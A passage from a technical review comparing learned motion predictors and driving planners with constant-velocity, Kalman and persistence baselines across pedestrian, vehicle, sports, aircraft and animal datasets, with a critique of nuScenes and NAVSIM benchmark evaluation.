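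Across the nine combinations of network and dataset, the Kalman filter lowered the average error by 25 per cent, training on real tracker output by 23 per cent, training on simulated noise by 39 per cent, and training on simulated noise with a teacher by 47 per cent. Real tracker output did worse than simulated noise possibly because the networks learned errors specific to one tracker. The form of the noise mattered most for VISTA, whose ADE on Oxford Town Centre was 0.92 m with independent errors and 0.64 m with persistent ones.

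All these versions also received an estimate of how reliable each position was, which combined the uncertainty of each detection with the uncertainty about which detection belonged to the person. For example, if two detections a metre apart are equally plausible, not knowing which is correct adds a standard deviation of 50 cm along the line between them. In a separate test with simulated noise, using uncertainty in both the input and the output lowered VISTA's ADE from 0.72 m to 0.64 m, a smaller improvement than the one from noise training.

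The training also made forecasts less overconfident. When VISTA was trained on clean data from Oxford Town Centre, the regions that should have contained the true position 95 per cent of the time did so only 26 per cent of the time. Training with simulated noise and a teacher raised this to 86 per cent, but made the regions almost ten times as large.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues don't report the same networks' errors on clean test tracks, so it is unclear how much of the error caused by noise these methods removed. They also did not test a constant-velocity baseline. The smoothing result suggests that any such comparison should use a Kalman filter with that baseline too.

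Automatically estimated tracks can be better training data than human annotations. In *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025), predictors trained on estimated vehicle tracks beat predictors trained on the official labels, which contained unnatural jumps in speed and position. The samples were small, but the result suggests that a track's smoothness can matter more than its source.

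### Are deep models or their training data to blame?

The largest study of transfer suggests that predictors do worse on unfamiliar datasets because their training data doesn't cover the scenes there. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a network called QCNet separately on each of 24 datasets and tested each copy on the other 23, for 552 pairs. They used a second network to turn each traffic scene into a list of 32 numbers, then measured how well the scenes in the training dataset covered those in the test dataset. Error tended to be higher where coverage was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two orderings match perfectly). The ratio of the two datasets' average speeds alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 with error.

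Waymo's data covered nuScenes, another driving dataset, far better than nuScenes covered Waymo's, which fits earlier findings that networks transfer better from Waymo to nuScenes than the other way. The pedestrian datasets differed greatly from most of the others, so adding large amounts of car data may do little to improve pedestrian forecasts. Networks retrained on a new place lost accuracy on their original data, and generally lost more when the two datasets were less alike.

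The failures in this section are therefore not inherent to deep models. MTR's error on the same Argoverse data was 0.41 m or 6.85 m, depending only on its training data, and training with noise roughly halved the errors of three existing networks. Hand-written rules can fail in a new place too, as Social Force did on the Stanford data. But the choice of model still matters when the training data are narrow. TrajEvo's rules were developed on the same few scenes the networks were trained on, yet they kept their lead, probably because a rule based on recent displacements can't learn much that is specific to one scene.

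However, broader data may not be enough to beat a constant-velocity model at forecasting pedestrians. GARFIELD, a general motion model in *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026), learned from varied data but was not trained for prediction. It roughly matched Social LSTM, a weak baseline, on the Stanford data. The missing experiment is to retrain a network on varied tracker output and compare it with a filtered constant-velocity model in a new city, with each model making one prediction per trajectory.

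## Where do learned motion predictors clearly beat extrapolation?

Trained models beat constant-velocity extrapolation by a wide margin in road traffic, on basketball courts and in busy airspace, even when each method makes only one prediction. People, cars and aircraft often change speed and direction in these settings, and crossings, lanes and flight procedures make some of those changes predictable.

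### Pedestrians in traffic

Two of the researchers who had found no network better than constant velocity on ETH/UCY later got the opposite result for pedestrians near roads. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used pedestrian tracks from Argoverse 2, a dataset that self-driving test vehicles recorded in city traffic and that includes a map of lanes and crosswalks. Each model made one prediction of each pedestrian's path over the next 6 seconds.

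Their own network, also called Snapshot, is small, with 140,000 parameters. It takes up to one second of positions, sampled ten times per second, for the pedestrian and the seven nearest road users, along with the 100 nearest line segments of the map. Two attention-based encoders process the tracks and the map, and a convolutional network outputs a single path. The researchers trained Snapshot to minimise ADE. The other three networks output several paths with probabilities, and the researchers scored the most likely one.

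| Model | New test set, ADE / FDE (m) | Original validation set, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.793 / 1.776 | 0.719 / 1.668 |
| SIMPL | 0.699 / 1.557 | 0.686 / 1.548 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.698 / 1.435 | 0.668 / 1.465 |
| QCNet | 0.693 / 1.474 | 0.654 / 1.474 |
| Snapshot, two positions | 0.617 / 1.342 | 0.648 / 1.423 |
| Snapshot, ten positions | 0.567 / 1.251 | 0.605 / 1.358 |

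Every network beat constant velocity on both sets. Snapshot's lead over QCNet is less certain. The most likely path is usually not the one with the smallest expected error, so a network trained to output one path has an advantage in this test. The new test set of 126,996 tracks also comes from overlapping windows that start every half-second, and it is unclear from the description whether all of a person's windows were kept on the same side of the split. If they weren't, the test favoured Snapshot. QCNet's 9 per cent lower ADE on the original validation set is therefore a more cautious estimate of what learning adds.

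The map was the most useful input. Removing it raised Snapshot's FDE by 20 cm, compared with 4 cm for removing all other road users. Extending the history from two positions to ten, a full second, lowered the FDE by 9 cm, whereas extra history had hardly helped on ETH/UCY. In one example, the model forecast from two positions that a pedestrian would cross the road, but the full second of history showed that the pedestrian's movement was changing.

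Even without the map, Snapshot's FDE was 33 cm lower than constant velocity's. Some of this lead may come from handling noise better. At ten positions per second, a 6-second constant-velocity forecast repeats the last displacement 60 times. If the baseline takes its velocity from the last two positions, 1 cm of independent noise in each puts the end point off by 86 cm in each coordinate. The two-position version of Snapshot cannot average over time, but it can learn to reduce implausible speeds. Testing against a constant-velocity baseline with a Kalman filter would show how much of the lead remains when the baseline also filters noise.

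### Cars, turns and lanes

*Probabilistic Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction with Lane Attention for Autonomous Vehicles* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares a Kalman filter with LSTMs for predicting the motion of cars. It uses the first Argoverse dataset, where models receive 2 seconds of history and predict the next 3 seconds. It also reports separate scores for the quarter of the tracks with turns or lane changes.

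The full model turns the car's track and the centre line of each nearby lane into vectors. It compares the track with every lane, uses softmax to give each lane a probability, and predicts a path towards a chosen lane. All models in this table made one guess, so the full model used the most probable lane.

| Model | All tracks, ADE / FDE (m) | Turns and lane changes, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
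| Constant-velocity Kalman filter | 2.22 / 5.09 | 3.17 / 7.60 |
| LSTM, velocities | 1.74 / 3.98 | 2.27 / 5.46 |
| LSTM, velocities and positions | 1.61 / 3.67 | 2.12 / 5.10 |
| The same with lanes | 1.50 / 3.37 | 1.90 / 4.37 |
| The same with lanes and other vehicles | 1.46 / 3.27 | 1.83 / 4.23 |

Adding lane information to the LSTM lowered its FDE by 30 cm on all tracks and by 73 cm on turns and lane changes. The full model also beat the Kalman filter on the remaining three quarters of the tracks, where the two columns imply an FDE of about 2.9 m for the model and 4.2 m for the filter. Most of these cars followed their lane, so much of the filter's error probably came from braking and accelerating, which an LSTM can partly predict from the last two seconds of motion. The comparison slightly favors the trained models, because Luo and colleagues report each model's best result on these same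 tracks.

The gap is larger on Argoverse 2, which has a 6-second horizon. *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports these results for cars, buses and motorcycles. A miss means that no guess ends within 2 m of the true end point.

| Model | Guesses | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 7.75 | 17.44 | 89% |
| LSTM | 1 | 3.05 | 8.28 | 85% |
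| LSTM with map | 1 | 5.07 | 12.71 | 90% |
| WIMP (map and neighbours) | 1 | 3.09 | 7.71 | 84% |
| GANet, leaderboard | 1 | 1.77 | 4.48 | 59% |
| GANet, leaderboard | 6 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 17% |

The GANet scores come from the December 2022 leaderboard, which used the final release of the data. The other models ran on an earlier release, so the comparison between the two groups is approximate.

The plain LSTM's FDE was less than half that of constant velocity, but it still missed in 85 per cent of cases. The LSTM with a map did far worse than the one without, unlike the lane model of Luo and colleagues, so how a network uses the map matters.

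The test was also unusually hard for constant velocity, because the researchers chose the recorded tracks they scored as most interesting, based on movement, map complexity and nearby road users. A sample of ordinary driving would contain more cars that keep their speed and direction. On the first Argoverse dataset, constant velocity had an FDE of 7.89 m, compared with 8.12 m for a nearest-neighbour method that used the map. Luo and colleagues' Kalman filter had an FDE of 5.09 m on the same dataset. The constant-velocity and Kalman filter scores may come from different parts of the data, but the difference suggests that smoothing matters for cars too.

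In a test by Li and colleagues on Waymo's data, constant velocity's FDE was eleven times MTR's. That exaggerates MTR's lead, because MTR made six guesses. Making six guesses cut GANet's FDE by a factor of more than three, so it is unlikely to explain all of MTR's lead.

### How much comes from depth?

Any trained model might beat constant velocity, or it might take a deep sequence model to do so. *Exploitation of Hidden Context in Dynamic Movement Forecasting* (Schelenz, Rajanna and colleagues, 2026) helps to roughly separate these possibilities because it tests a small feedforward network as well as deeper ones. It uses tracks of NBA basketball players from the 2015–16 season, recorded 25 times per second. Each model received 2 seconds of history and made one forecast.

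| Model | 0.48 s ahead, ADE / FDE (m) | 2 s ahead, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.99 / 2.49 |
| Small feedforward network | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.76 / 1.85 |
| Transformer | 0.11 / 0.24 | 0.74 / 1.66 |
| Graph network | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 1.62 |
| LSTM | 0.09 / 0.19 | 0.68 / 1.62 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 1.51 |

The best model at 2 seconds, the CNN-LSTM, puts a convolutional layer before an LSTM and also receives the distances to the nearest player or ball and to the two baskets. It beat constant velocity by 32 cm in ADE and 98 cm in FDE. The small feedforward network, trained on past velocities, beat constant velocity by 23 cm and 64 cm, so it accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the gain in ADE and 65 per cent of the gain in FDE. The plain LSTM added most of the rest. The transformer beat the feedforward network by only 2 cm in ADE, which the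 researchers attributed to too little training data.

This separation is imperfect because the models also differ in their inputs. For example, the transformer and the graph network received positions as well as velocities. Schelenz and colleagues call the feedforward network "Linear", but it isn't a linear forecaster because it has two layers followed by a nonlinear step. Testing a true linear forecaster would show how much of the gain could come from just a better average of past velocities. That share could be large, because the constant-velocity model repeats a displacement measured over a twenty-fifth of a second.

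The basketball results also show that the lead grows with the horizon when the models and players stay the same. Up to 0.12 seconds, constant velocity and the feedforward network were the most accurate. At 0.48 seconds, the transformer had the same FDE as constant velocity, and at 2 seconds its FDE was a third lower. A player can hardly change course in a tenth of a second but can stop and run back in 2 seconds. The lead also held for unfamiliar players. Four networks trained on one team's games had FDEs only 2 to 7 cm higher in a match between two other teams.

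### Aircraft near an airport

For air traffic, the results depend on model size and the number of guesses. *FlowATC* covers 12 days of traffic around San Francisco, with about 1.15 million overlapping training windows and 63,016 test windows. The models predict horizontal positions about 128 seconds ahead from a history of similar length. The FlowATC transformer turns random noise into a possible path in 20 small steps, so each guess is a random draw.

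| Model | Parameters (millions) | One guess, ADE / FDE (m) | Best of 20, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | none | 1,344 / 3,480 | same |
| LSTM | 1.5 | 1,305 / 2,749 | same |
| FlowATC, small version | 1.5 | 1,314 / 3,148 | 391 / 686 |
| FlowATC, large version | 20.7 | 903 / 2,157 | 307 / 577 |

With one guess and 1.5 million parameters, neither network beat extrapolation by much on average displacement error (ADE). The LSTM cut final displacement error (FDE) by 21 per cent, because aircraft mostly fly straight at first and turn later in the window. The large FlowATC model cut ADE by 33 per cent and FDE by 38 per cent, even though scoring a single random draw raises its error. We can't tell from this comparison whether an LSTM of the same size would have done as well.

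FlowATC keeps absolute coordinates, which lets it learn where aircraft usually turn towards a runway. This helps because the test flights use the same airspace as the training flights. The learned turning locations would be of little use at another airport without new training data. Absolute positions misled pedestrian networks when researchers tested them in a new scene.

### Moving objects in video

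The laws of physics can also make changes in velocity predictable. Xiao and Ghaffari (2026), in *LaWM*, predicted the motion of objects in real video, including falling balls, swinging pendulums and objects sliding down slopes. Their system tracks an object through six frames, infers energy and friction terms for that clip, and solves the resulting equation of motion for each of the next ten positions. The errors in the table are in units of the training data's standard deviation, and every method received the same tracked positions.

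| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Constant acceleration | 0.744 |
| Persistence | 0.616 |
| Formula for the known type of motion | 0.550 |
| Constant velocity | 0.449 |
| Constant velocity, Kalman filter | 0.446 |
| LaWM | 0.368 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.362 |
| Transformer | 0.361 |
| Small feedforward network | 0.355 |

All the trained models in the table beat constant velocity by about 20 per cent. The small feedforward network had the lowest mean error, so depth again brought no measurable improvement. Built-in physics did not lower the mean error either, although LaWM had the lowest median error.

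The formula had the correct law of motion for each clip, such as a parabola for a thrown ball, yet it predicted less accurately than constant velocity. Fitting its parameters to six noisy positions apparently added more error than the correct law removed, which illustrates the tradeoff between bias and variance. The trained models learned from 819 clips which motions were plausible. With only a tenth of those clips, LaWM was still the best of the trained models, but its error was 0.504, higher than constant velocity's. With a quarter of them, its error was 0.426, slightly lower than constant velocity's.

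*LaWM* reports a larger gap in its main comparison, 0.368 against 0.615 for a transformer, but that transformer received positions from a less accurate tracker. With the better tracker, even constant velocity did much better than 0.615. On these videos, using a more accurate tracker helped more than using a trained predictor.

### When the baseline to beat is no motion

Constant velocity is the wrong baseline for movements that soon stop or reverse, such as a swinging arm or a turning head. Persistence, which repeats the last observed pose, is often better. Martinez, Black and Romero (2017), in *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks*, found that persistence matched or beat the leading recurrent networks over short horizons. Those networks often produced a visible jump between the last observed pose and the first predicted one. The researchers changed the network to predict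 the change from the previous pose, so it starts from a prediction of no motion. They also trained it on its own predictions. The new network was more accurate than the earlier ones.

Research on 360-degree video went through a similar correction. Viewers with a headset see only part of the picture, so a streaming service can save data by predicting where they will look next. *TRACK* (Romero Rondón, Sassatelli and colleagues, 2021) re-tested networks that combined past head positions with the content of the video. All of them did worse than baselines that used past head positions alone. The content became useful only for horizons beyond 2 to 3 seconds, longer than the earlier studies had considered. The paper's own network, which processes head positions in a separate recurrent unit, beat the earlier methods by up to 20 per cent at horizons of 2 to 5 seconds.

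Such results depend strongly on the amount of movement, as recent work on animals shows. In *Forecasting Motion in the Wild*, Thakkar, Ginosar and colleagues (2026) tracked many points on each animal in nearly 300 hours of video and predicted their positions about 2 seconds ahead. Most animals moved little and a few moved a lot. In a test set with equal numbers of slow, medium and fast clips, persistence placed 54 per cent of points close to their true positions, averaged over five distance limits, compared with 41 per cent for constant velocity and 60 per cent for the researchers' transformer. On the fast clips, persistence fell to 12 per cent and the transformer to 26 per cent.

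The transformer's scores are the best of five forecasts, so they overstate its lead. ATM, another trained model in the study, makes a single forecast. Its average error on lions, tigers and leopards was lower than that of persistence (0.057 against 0.076), but it placed fewer points close to their true positions (48 against 55 per cent). It did better than persistence when an animal moved far, and worse when the animal barely moved.

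*TrackCast* (Lin, Weber and Clark, 2026) separates an animal's overall movement from changes in its shape, such as the swing of its legs. It reconstructs the animal's whole surface in 3D from video and predicts 2.4 seconds ahead. The errors below are in grid units, 64 of which span the space around the animal. They come from the largest set of real videos, and every method made one guess.

| Method | Overall position | Shape |
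|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 23.60 | 8.36 |
| Persistence | 20.03 | 5.05 |
| MolmoMotion, retrained | 14.88 | 5.38 |
| PointWorld | 14.62 | 5.30 |
| TrackCast | 14.76 | 4.74 |

All three trained models were much better than persistence at predicting where the animal would be. Only TrackCast was better at predicting its shape, by 6 per cent. On computer-animated animals, whose tracks come directly from the animation, TrackCast cut the shape error by about half. On cloth and other soft objects handled by robots, it predicted shape no better than persistence when limited to one prediction. The reference positions for the real videos are reconstructions, and the hidden side of each animal is a plausible guess, so small differences in shape error may not be reliable.

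### What the wins have in common

The table gives the main single-guess results as FDE skill scores relative to constant velocity. The ETH/UCY row uses the scores from the earlier test of five networks.

| Case | Horizon | Model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, ETH/UCY | 4.8 s | Trajectron++ | −0.02 |
| Basketball players | 0.48 s | CNN-LSTM | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians in traffic | 6 s | Snapshot | 0.30 |
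| Cars, Argoverse 1 | 3 s | LSTM with lanes and vehicles | 0.36 |
| Aircraft | about 128 s | FlowATC, large version | 0.38 |
| Basketball players | 2 s | CNN-LSTM | 0.39 |
| Cars turning or changing lanes | 3 s | LSTM with lanes and vehicles | 0.44 |
| Vehicles, Argoverse 2 | 6 s | LSTM | 0.53 |

The order seems to depend on whether the person or vehicle is likely to change course within the forecast horizon. The horizon's length in seconds does not explain it. Basketball players change course within 2 seconds, but most pedestrians on ETH/UCY keep walking straight for 4.8 seconds.

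Frequent changes in speed or direction make constant-velocity predictions worse, but a network can do better only if its input indicates which change is coming. Lanes and crosswalks do this in traffic, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments that removed them from the input. The evidence in the other cases is more circumstantial. Aircraft follow published routes to a runway, players move in relation to the ball and the baskets, and a pendulum swings back. A pedestrian on an open square gives far fewer clues.

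Networks also need enough examples to learn what the clues mean. The *Snapshot* benchmark and *FlowATC* each have more than a million windows, although these overlap and so contain less independent information than the same number of separate windows would. ETH/UCY has four training scenes at a time. But *LaWM* shows that a few hundred clips can be enough when the motions are simple, and that constant velocity is the better choice with fewer than a hundred.

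Most of these models also had the advantage of being tested in settings similar to those they were trained in. The aircraft flew in the same airspace, and the basketball players followed the same rules on the same kind of court. MTR predicted motion much better than constant velocity on Waymo's roads, but much worse when Li and colleagues moved it to Argoverse's.

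## How much of a driving benchmark can be solved by keeping course?

A self-driving car has to plan its own path as well as forecast what other road users will do. Many planners are now "end-to-end" networks, which turn camera images directly into a path for the next few seconds. For several years researchers compared them mainly on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short drives, and judged each plan by its distance from the path the human driver took. In 2023, a small network with no camera input beat the camera-based planners on this measure.

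### Scoring a plan against the human driver

On nuScenes, a planner receives images from cameras around the car and a command to go left, straight or right. It may also receive the car's own state, such as its speed, acceleration and turning rate. It outputs six future positions for the car, one every half-second for 3 seconds. The evaluation is open-loop, which means the car follows the human driver's path whatever the planner outputs, so a bad plan doesn't affect later ones.

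The usual path error is the average of three ADEs, taken over the first second, the first two seconds and all three seconds. The first second counts in all of them, so it carries 61 per cent of the weight, compared with 11 per cent for the last second. A car can hardly change course within a second, so this weighting favours plans that continue the current motion. Another score, the collision rate, is based on whether a car-sized box at each planned position overlaps with another road user.

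The command also comes from the recording. It is "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than 2 m sideways over the next 3 seconds, so it leaks information about the path the planner has to predict.

### A planner without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested how well a planner could score without seeing the road. Their planner, AD-MLP, is a feedforward network with two hidden layers and about 283,000 parameters. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its linear and angular velocity and acceleration, and the driving command.

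AD-MLP had an average path error of 0.29 m. VAD-Base, the best camera-based planner in the comparison, had an error of 0.37 m, about a quarter more, even though it received images as well as the same information about the car's motion. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14 per cent against 0.19, but the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

The leaked command does not explain the result. Without it, AD-MLP's error was 0.35 m, still slightly below that of VAD-Base, which had the command. Removing velocity as well raised the error to 0.49 m, and with only past positions and headings it was 0.97 m. The comparison is weaker because Zhai and colleagues copied the camera planners' scores from another paper. They call AD-MLP an "impractical toy" and present it only as evidence about the benchmark.

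### What the cameras added

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, scored all the planners with the same code. They removed the past positions from AD-MLP's input because a human driver had produced them. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the command. They also tested a simpler baseline, driving straight on at the current speed, which is the constant-velocity model applied to the car itself. Finally, they introduced a score for how often a planned path hits the edge of the road.

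| Planner | Receives car's own motion | Path error (m) | Collisions | Road-edge hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | yes | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | yes | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | no | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | no | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | yes | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Driving straight on had a lower path error than either camera planner when the planners did not know the car's speed. When they did, both easily beat driving straight on, but neither had a lower path error than Ego-MLP, which is also a trained network. Ego-MLP's error was 58 per cent below that of driving straight on, probably because acceleration indicates braking and the command indicates turns.

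Li and colleagues found that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, so cameras can do little to reduce the average path error. Their benefit shows in the road-edge score. UniAD, which uses cameras, hit the edge about half as often as Ego-MLP, which doesn't, even though UniAD's path error was higher.

The researchers then changed the inputs of the trained VAD-Base, in the version that receives the car's own motion.

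| Change to the input | Path error (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33% |
| Simulated snow in the images | 0.45 | 0.32% |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% |

With blank images, the network detected no objects, yet its path error rose by only 9 cm. When a version trained without data on the car's own motion was given blank images, its error rose from 1.25 m to 4.33 m. The same architecture can therefore learn to use its cameras, but it hardly does so when it can rely on speed instead. The test with altered speeds is weaker evidence of a fault, because any planner that relies on measured speed will plan the wrong path if the measurement is wrong.

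A benchmark made up mostly of straight driving can also make useful information look harmful. When Li and colleagues also trained their own simple camera planner to recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent on turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight stretches. The overall collision rate went up because turns make up only 13 per cent of the test samples.

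Optimising for a single score can be just as misleading. UniAD normally includes a final step that moves the planned path away from other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the rate of road-edge hits from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. The road-edge score can also mislead, since a stationary car rarely hits the edge.

### How NAVSIM removed the easy scenes

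*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark with different scenes and a different score. It uses 120 hours of driving from nuPlan, a larger dataset. The planner receives sensor data once and outputs a fixed path for the next 4 seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as open-loop evaluation, because the planner gets no feedback and the other road users don't react to the car.

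The score for a scene is

score = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it doesn't. A 0 on either makes the whole score 0. EP is the car's progress along its route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed achieves. TTC is 0 if extending the car's current motion ever brings it too close to a collision, and C is 0 if the car brakes, accelerates or jerks too hard. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 60 per cent of PDM-Closed's progress scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 83 per cent.

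On *NAVSIM*'s unfiltered data, a constant-velocity rule, which holds speed and heading, scored 79 per cent and the human drivers scored 91 per cent. *NAVSIM* then removed every scene in which the rule scored above 80 per cent. It also removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 80 per cent, to exclude annotation errors and scenes without an acceptable solution. After filtering, constant velocity scored 22 per cent and the humans 95 per cent. The filtered data contain about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes.

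The filter guarantees part of the drop from 79 to 22 per cent, because it removes scenes on which constant velocity does well. Every remaining scene has a constant-velocity score of at most 80 per cent and a human score of at least 80 per cent. Kothari and colleagues' pedestrian benchmark has the same problem, because it left out paths that a Kalman filter predicted well. Filtering scenes is a sensible way to find those that separate good planners from bad ones, but the 22 per cent is not an estimate of how constant velocity performs in ordinary driving.

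The 79 per cent is that estimate, and it shows that most driving is uneventful. Since no score can exceed 100 per cent, the two constant-velocity averages imply that the filter removed at least 73 per cent of the scenes. A score of 79 per cent is still far from competent driving. The benchmark scores each 4-second stretch separately, so a car that leaves the road in one stretch out of ten can have a high average and still crash within a minute.

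### Where planners stand on NAVSIM in 2026

*NAVSIM* also tested a network like Ego-MLP, which receives only the car's velocity, its acceleration and the command. This network scored 65.6 on the filtered test scenes, while TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, scored 84.0, so the sensors clearly mattered here. Removing speed and acceleration from TransFuser's inputs lowered its score by only about 2 points.

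*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, January 2026) reported a score of 94.6 for DrivoR, a transformer with about 40 million parameters, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. DrivoR scored 99.1 for avoiding collisions and 99.2 for staying in the drivable area, while the humans scored 100 on both. It largely made up for this with more progress, scoring 91.6 compared with 87.5. A collision score of 99.1 corresponds to roughly one collision per hundred 4-second scenes, which would be unacceptable on a road, even though these scenes are harder than average. DrivoR also learned to predict the parts of the score and picks its path accordingly, whereas the human drivers were not trying to maximize the score.

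Small differences between planners on this benchmark mean little, since three training runs of TransFuser scored between 83.3 and 84.4. In *S2Planner*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 88.03 for their planner but warn that they chose the version with the highest test score, a form of test-set leakage. They also note that they did not compare it with a network that receives only the car's own state.

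Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) developed the successor, NAVSIM v2, in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. It uses harder scenes, such as unprotected turns and dense traffic, and tests whether a planner can recover from its own deviations. The planner first makes a plan for a recorded scene. It then plans again from several artificial views of the same place 4 seconds later, each rendered from a slightly different position. Views close to where the first plan ended count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. The score also covers obeying traffic lights, keeping in lane and driving in the correct direction.

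| Planner | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 20.6 | 11.4 |
| Network without cameras | 65.6 | 14.1 |
| LTF, cameras only | 83.8 | 25.1 |
| DrivoR | 94.6 | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 89.1 | 56.6 |

The two columns are on different scales because NAVSIM v2 multiplies the scores from two stages, so a planner that gets 74 per cent in both ends up with 55. The change in the gaps between planners is more informative. The network without cameras led constant velocity by 45 points on the first version and by less than 3 on the second. In the recorded scenes of NAVSIM v2, it was still better at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but in the artificial views it was worse at both. It may have done so badly after a deviation because it had learned from cars that were already where a human driver would have put them.

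PDM-Closed narrowly beat DrivoR on the harder benchmark, but it has two advantages. It receives the true positions of other road users and a detailed map, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. The benchmark also scores progress relative to PDM-Closed, so PDM-Closed automatically gets almost full marks on that measure.

### Does a small path error mean good driving?

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 20 seconds. A planner that uses only the car's past motion will predict that it stays still, which is right in nearly every frame. When the light turns green, the planner is briefly wrong, until the human driver moves off and the recorded speed rises. This brief error barely affects its score in open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner controls the car, so the speed stays at zero and the car never leaves the light.

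The nuPlan benchmark has an open-loop score, which rewards closeness to the human path, and a closed-loop score, which comes from a 15-second simulation where the planner controls the car and updates its plan ten times per second. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) tested both learned and rule-based planners on it. The simplest rule in the study was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which follows the lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. Its closed-loop score was 76 to 77 out of 100, higher than that of the best learned planner.

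PDM-Closed builds on the IDM. It generates several candidate paths along the lane, simulates each one, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best. This raised the closed-loop score to between 92 and 93, although the open-loop score was only 42. In other words, it drove well in simulation but not much like the recorded human driver. PDM-Closed is a far more capable rule than constant velocity because it uses the lanes and responds to traffic.

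The review *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that a variant called PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction only to the later part of the planned path, which has little influence on the driving because the car replans long before reaching it. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, scoring 93 in both closed-loop tests and 83 in the open-loop test. The correction had roughly doubled the open-loop score but left the driving almost unchanged.

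PDM-Closed is much weaker in unusual situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners on rare events such as jaywalkers and parked cars blocking the lane. PDM-Closed had the best overall score, but it was only 42 per cent, and it did worse than the plain IDM with jaywalkers. PDM-Closed looks only 2 seconds ahead when comparing speeds.

Path error also seems to be a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners in nuPlan and found almost no correlation between ADE and the closed-loop score. The NAVSIM-style score did much better, with a correlation of 0.83 for one stage and 0.89 for two. Some of this agreement is expected because the NAVSIM score is modelled on nuPlan's closed-loop score. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not compared either score with real vehicles' performance.

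Bench2Drive provides a more independent test because it uses a different simulator, with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score across seven planners, though the values in its table give −0.14. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but with only seven planners even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The study by Cao and colleagues is therefore better evidence that path error fails to predict driving performance.

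Across eight planners, NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive results. The main exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower Bench2Drive rank to overly cautious driving. That explanation is doubtful, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two planners that moved ahead of it in the Bench2Drive ranking, and the scoring rules used for this comparison do not lower the driving score for slow driving.

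Path error can still be useful for comparing versions of one planner. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as the researchers gave a single type of network more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different types of network, which benchmark rankings are supposed to compare.

Even a high NAVSIM score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving. Kirby and colleagues tested DrivoR without further training in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator built from other driving datasets. It did better than the three other planners they tested, but completed only 49.8 per cent of the route on average. The unfamiliar roads and cameras probably account for some of the failures.

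## Have recurrent networks beaten classical forecasts and the last value?

Recurrent networks have beaten both classical forecasts and the last value, but mainly when one network was trained on thousands of series. When researchers trained a separate small network on each series, it usually lost to classical methods. A 2026 study found no network that beat repeating the last value on the daily level of the S&P 500. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, forecasting contests that began in 1982. In the recent ones, entrants forecast values that the organisers kept hidden, which makes it hard to tune a model to the test data.

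### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level, l. After each new value, it moves the level part of the way towards that value:

l(t) = α·y(t) + (1−α)·l(t−1)

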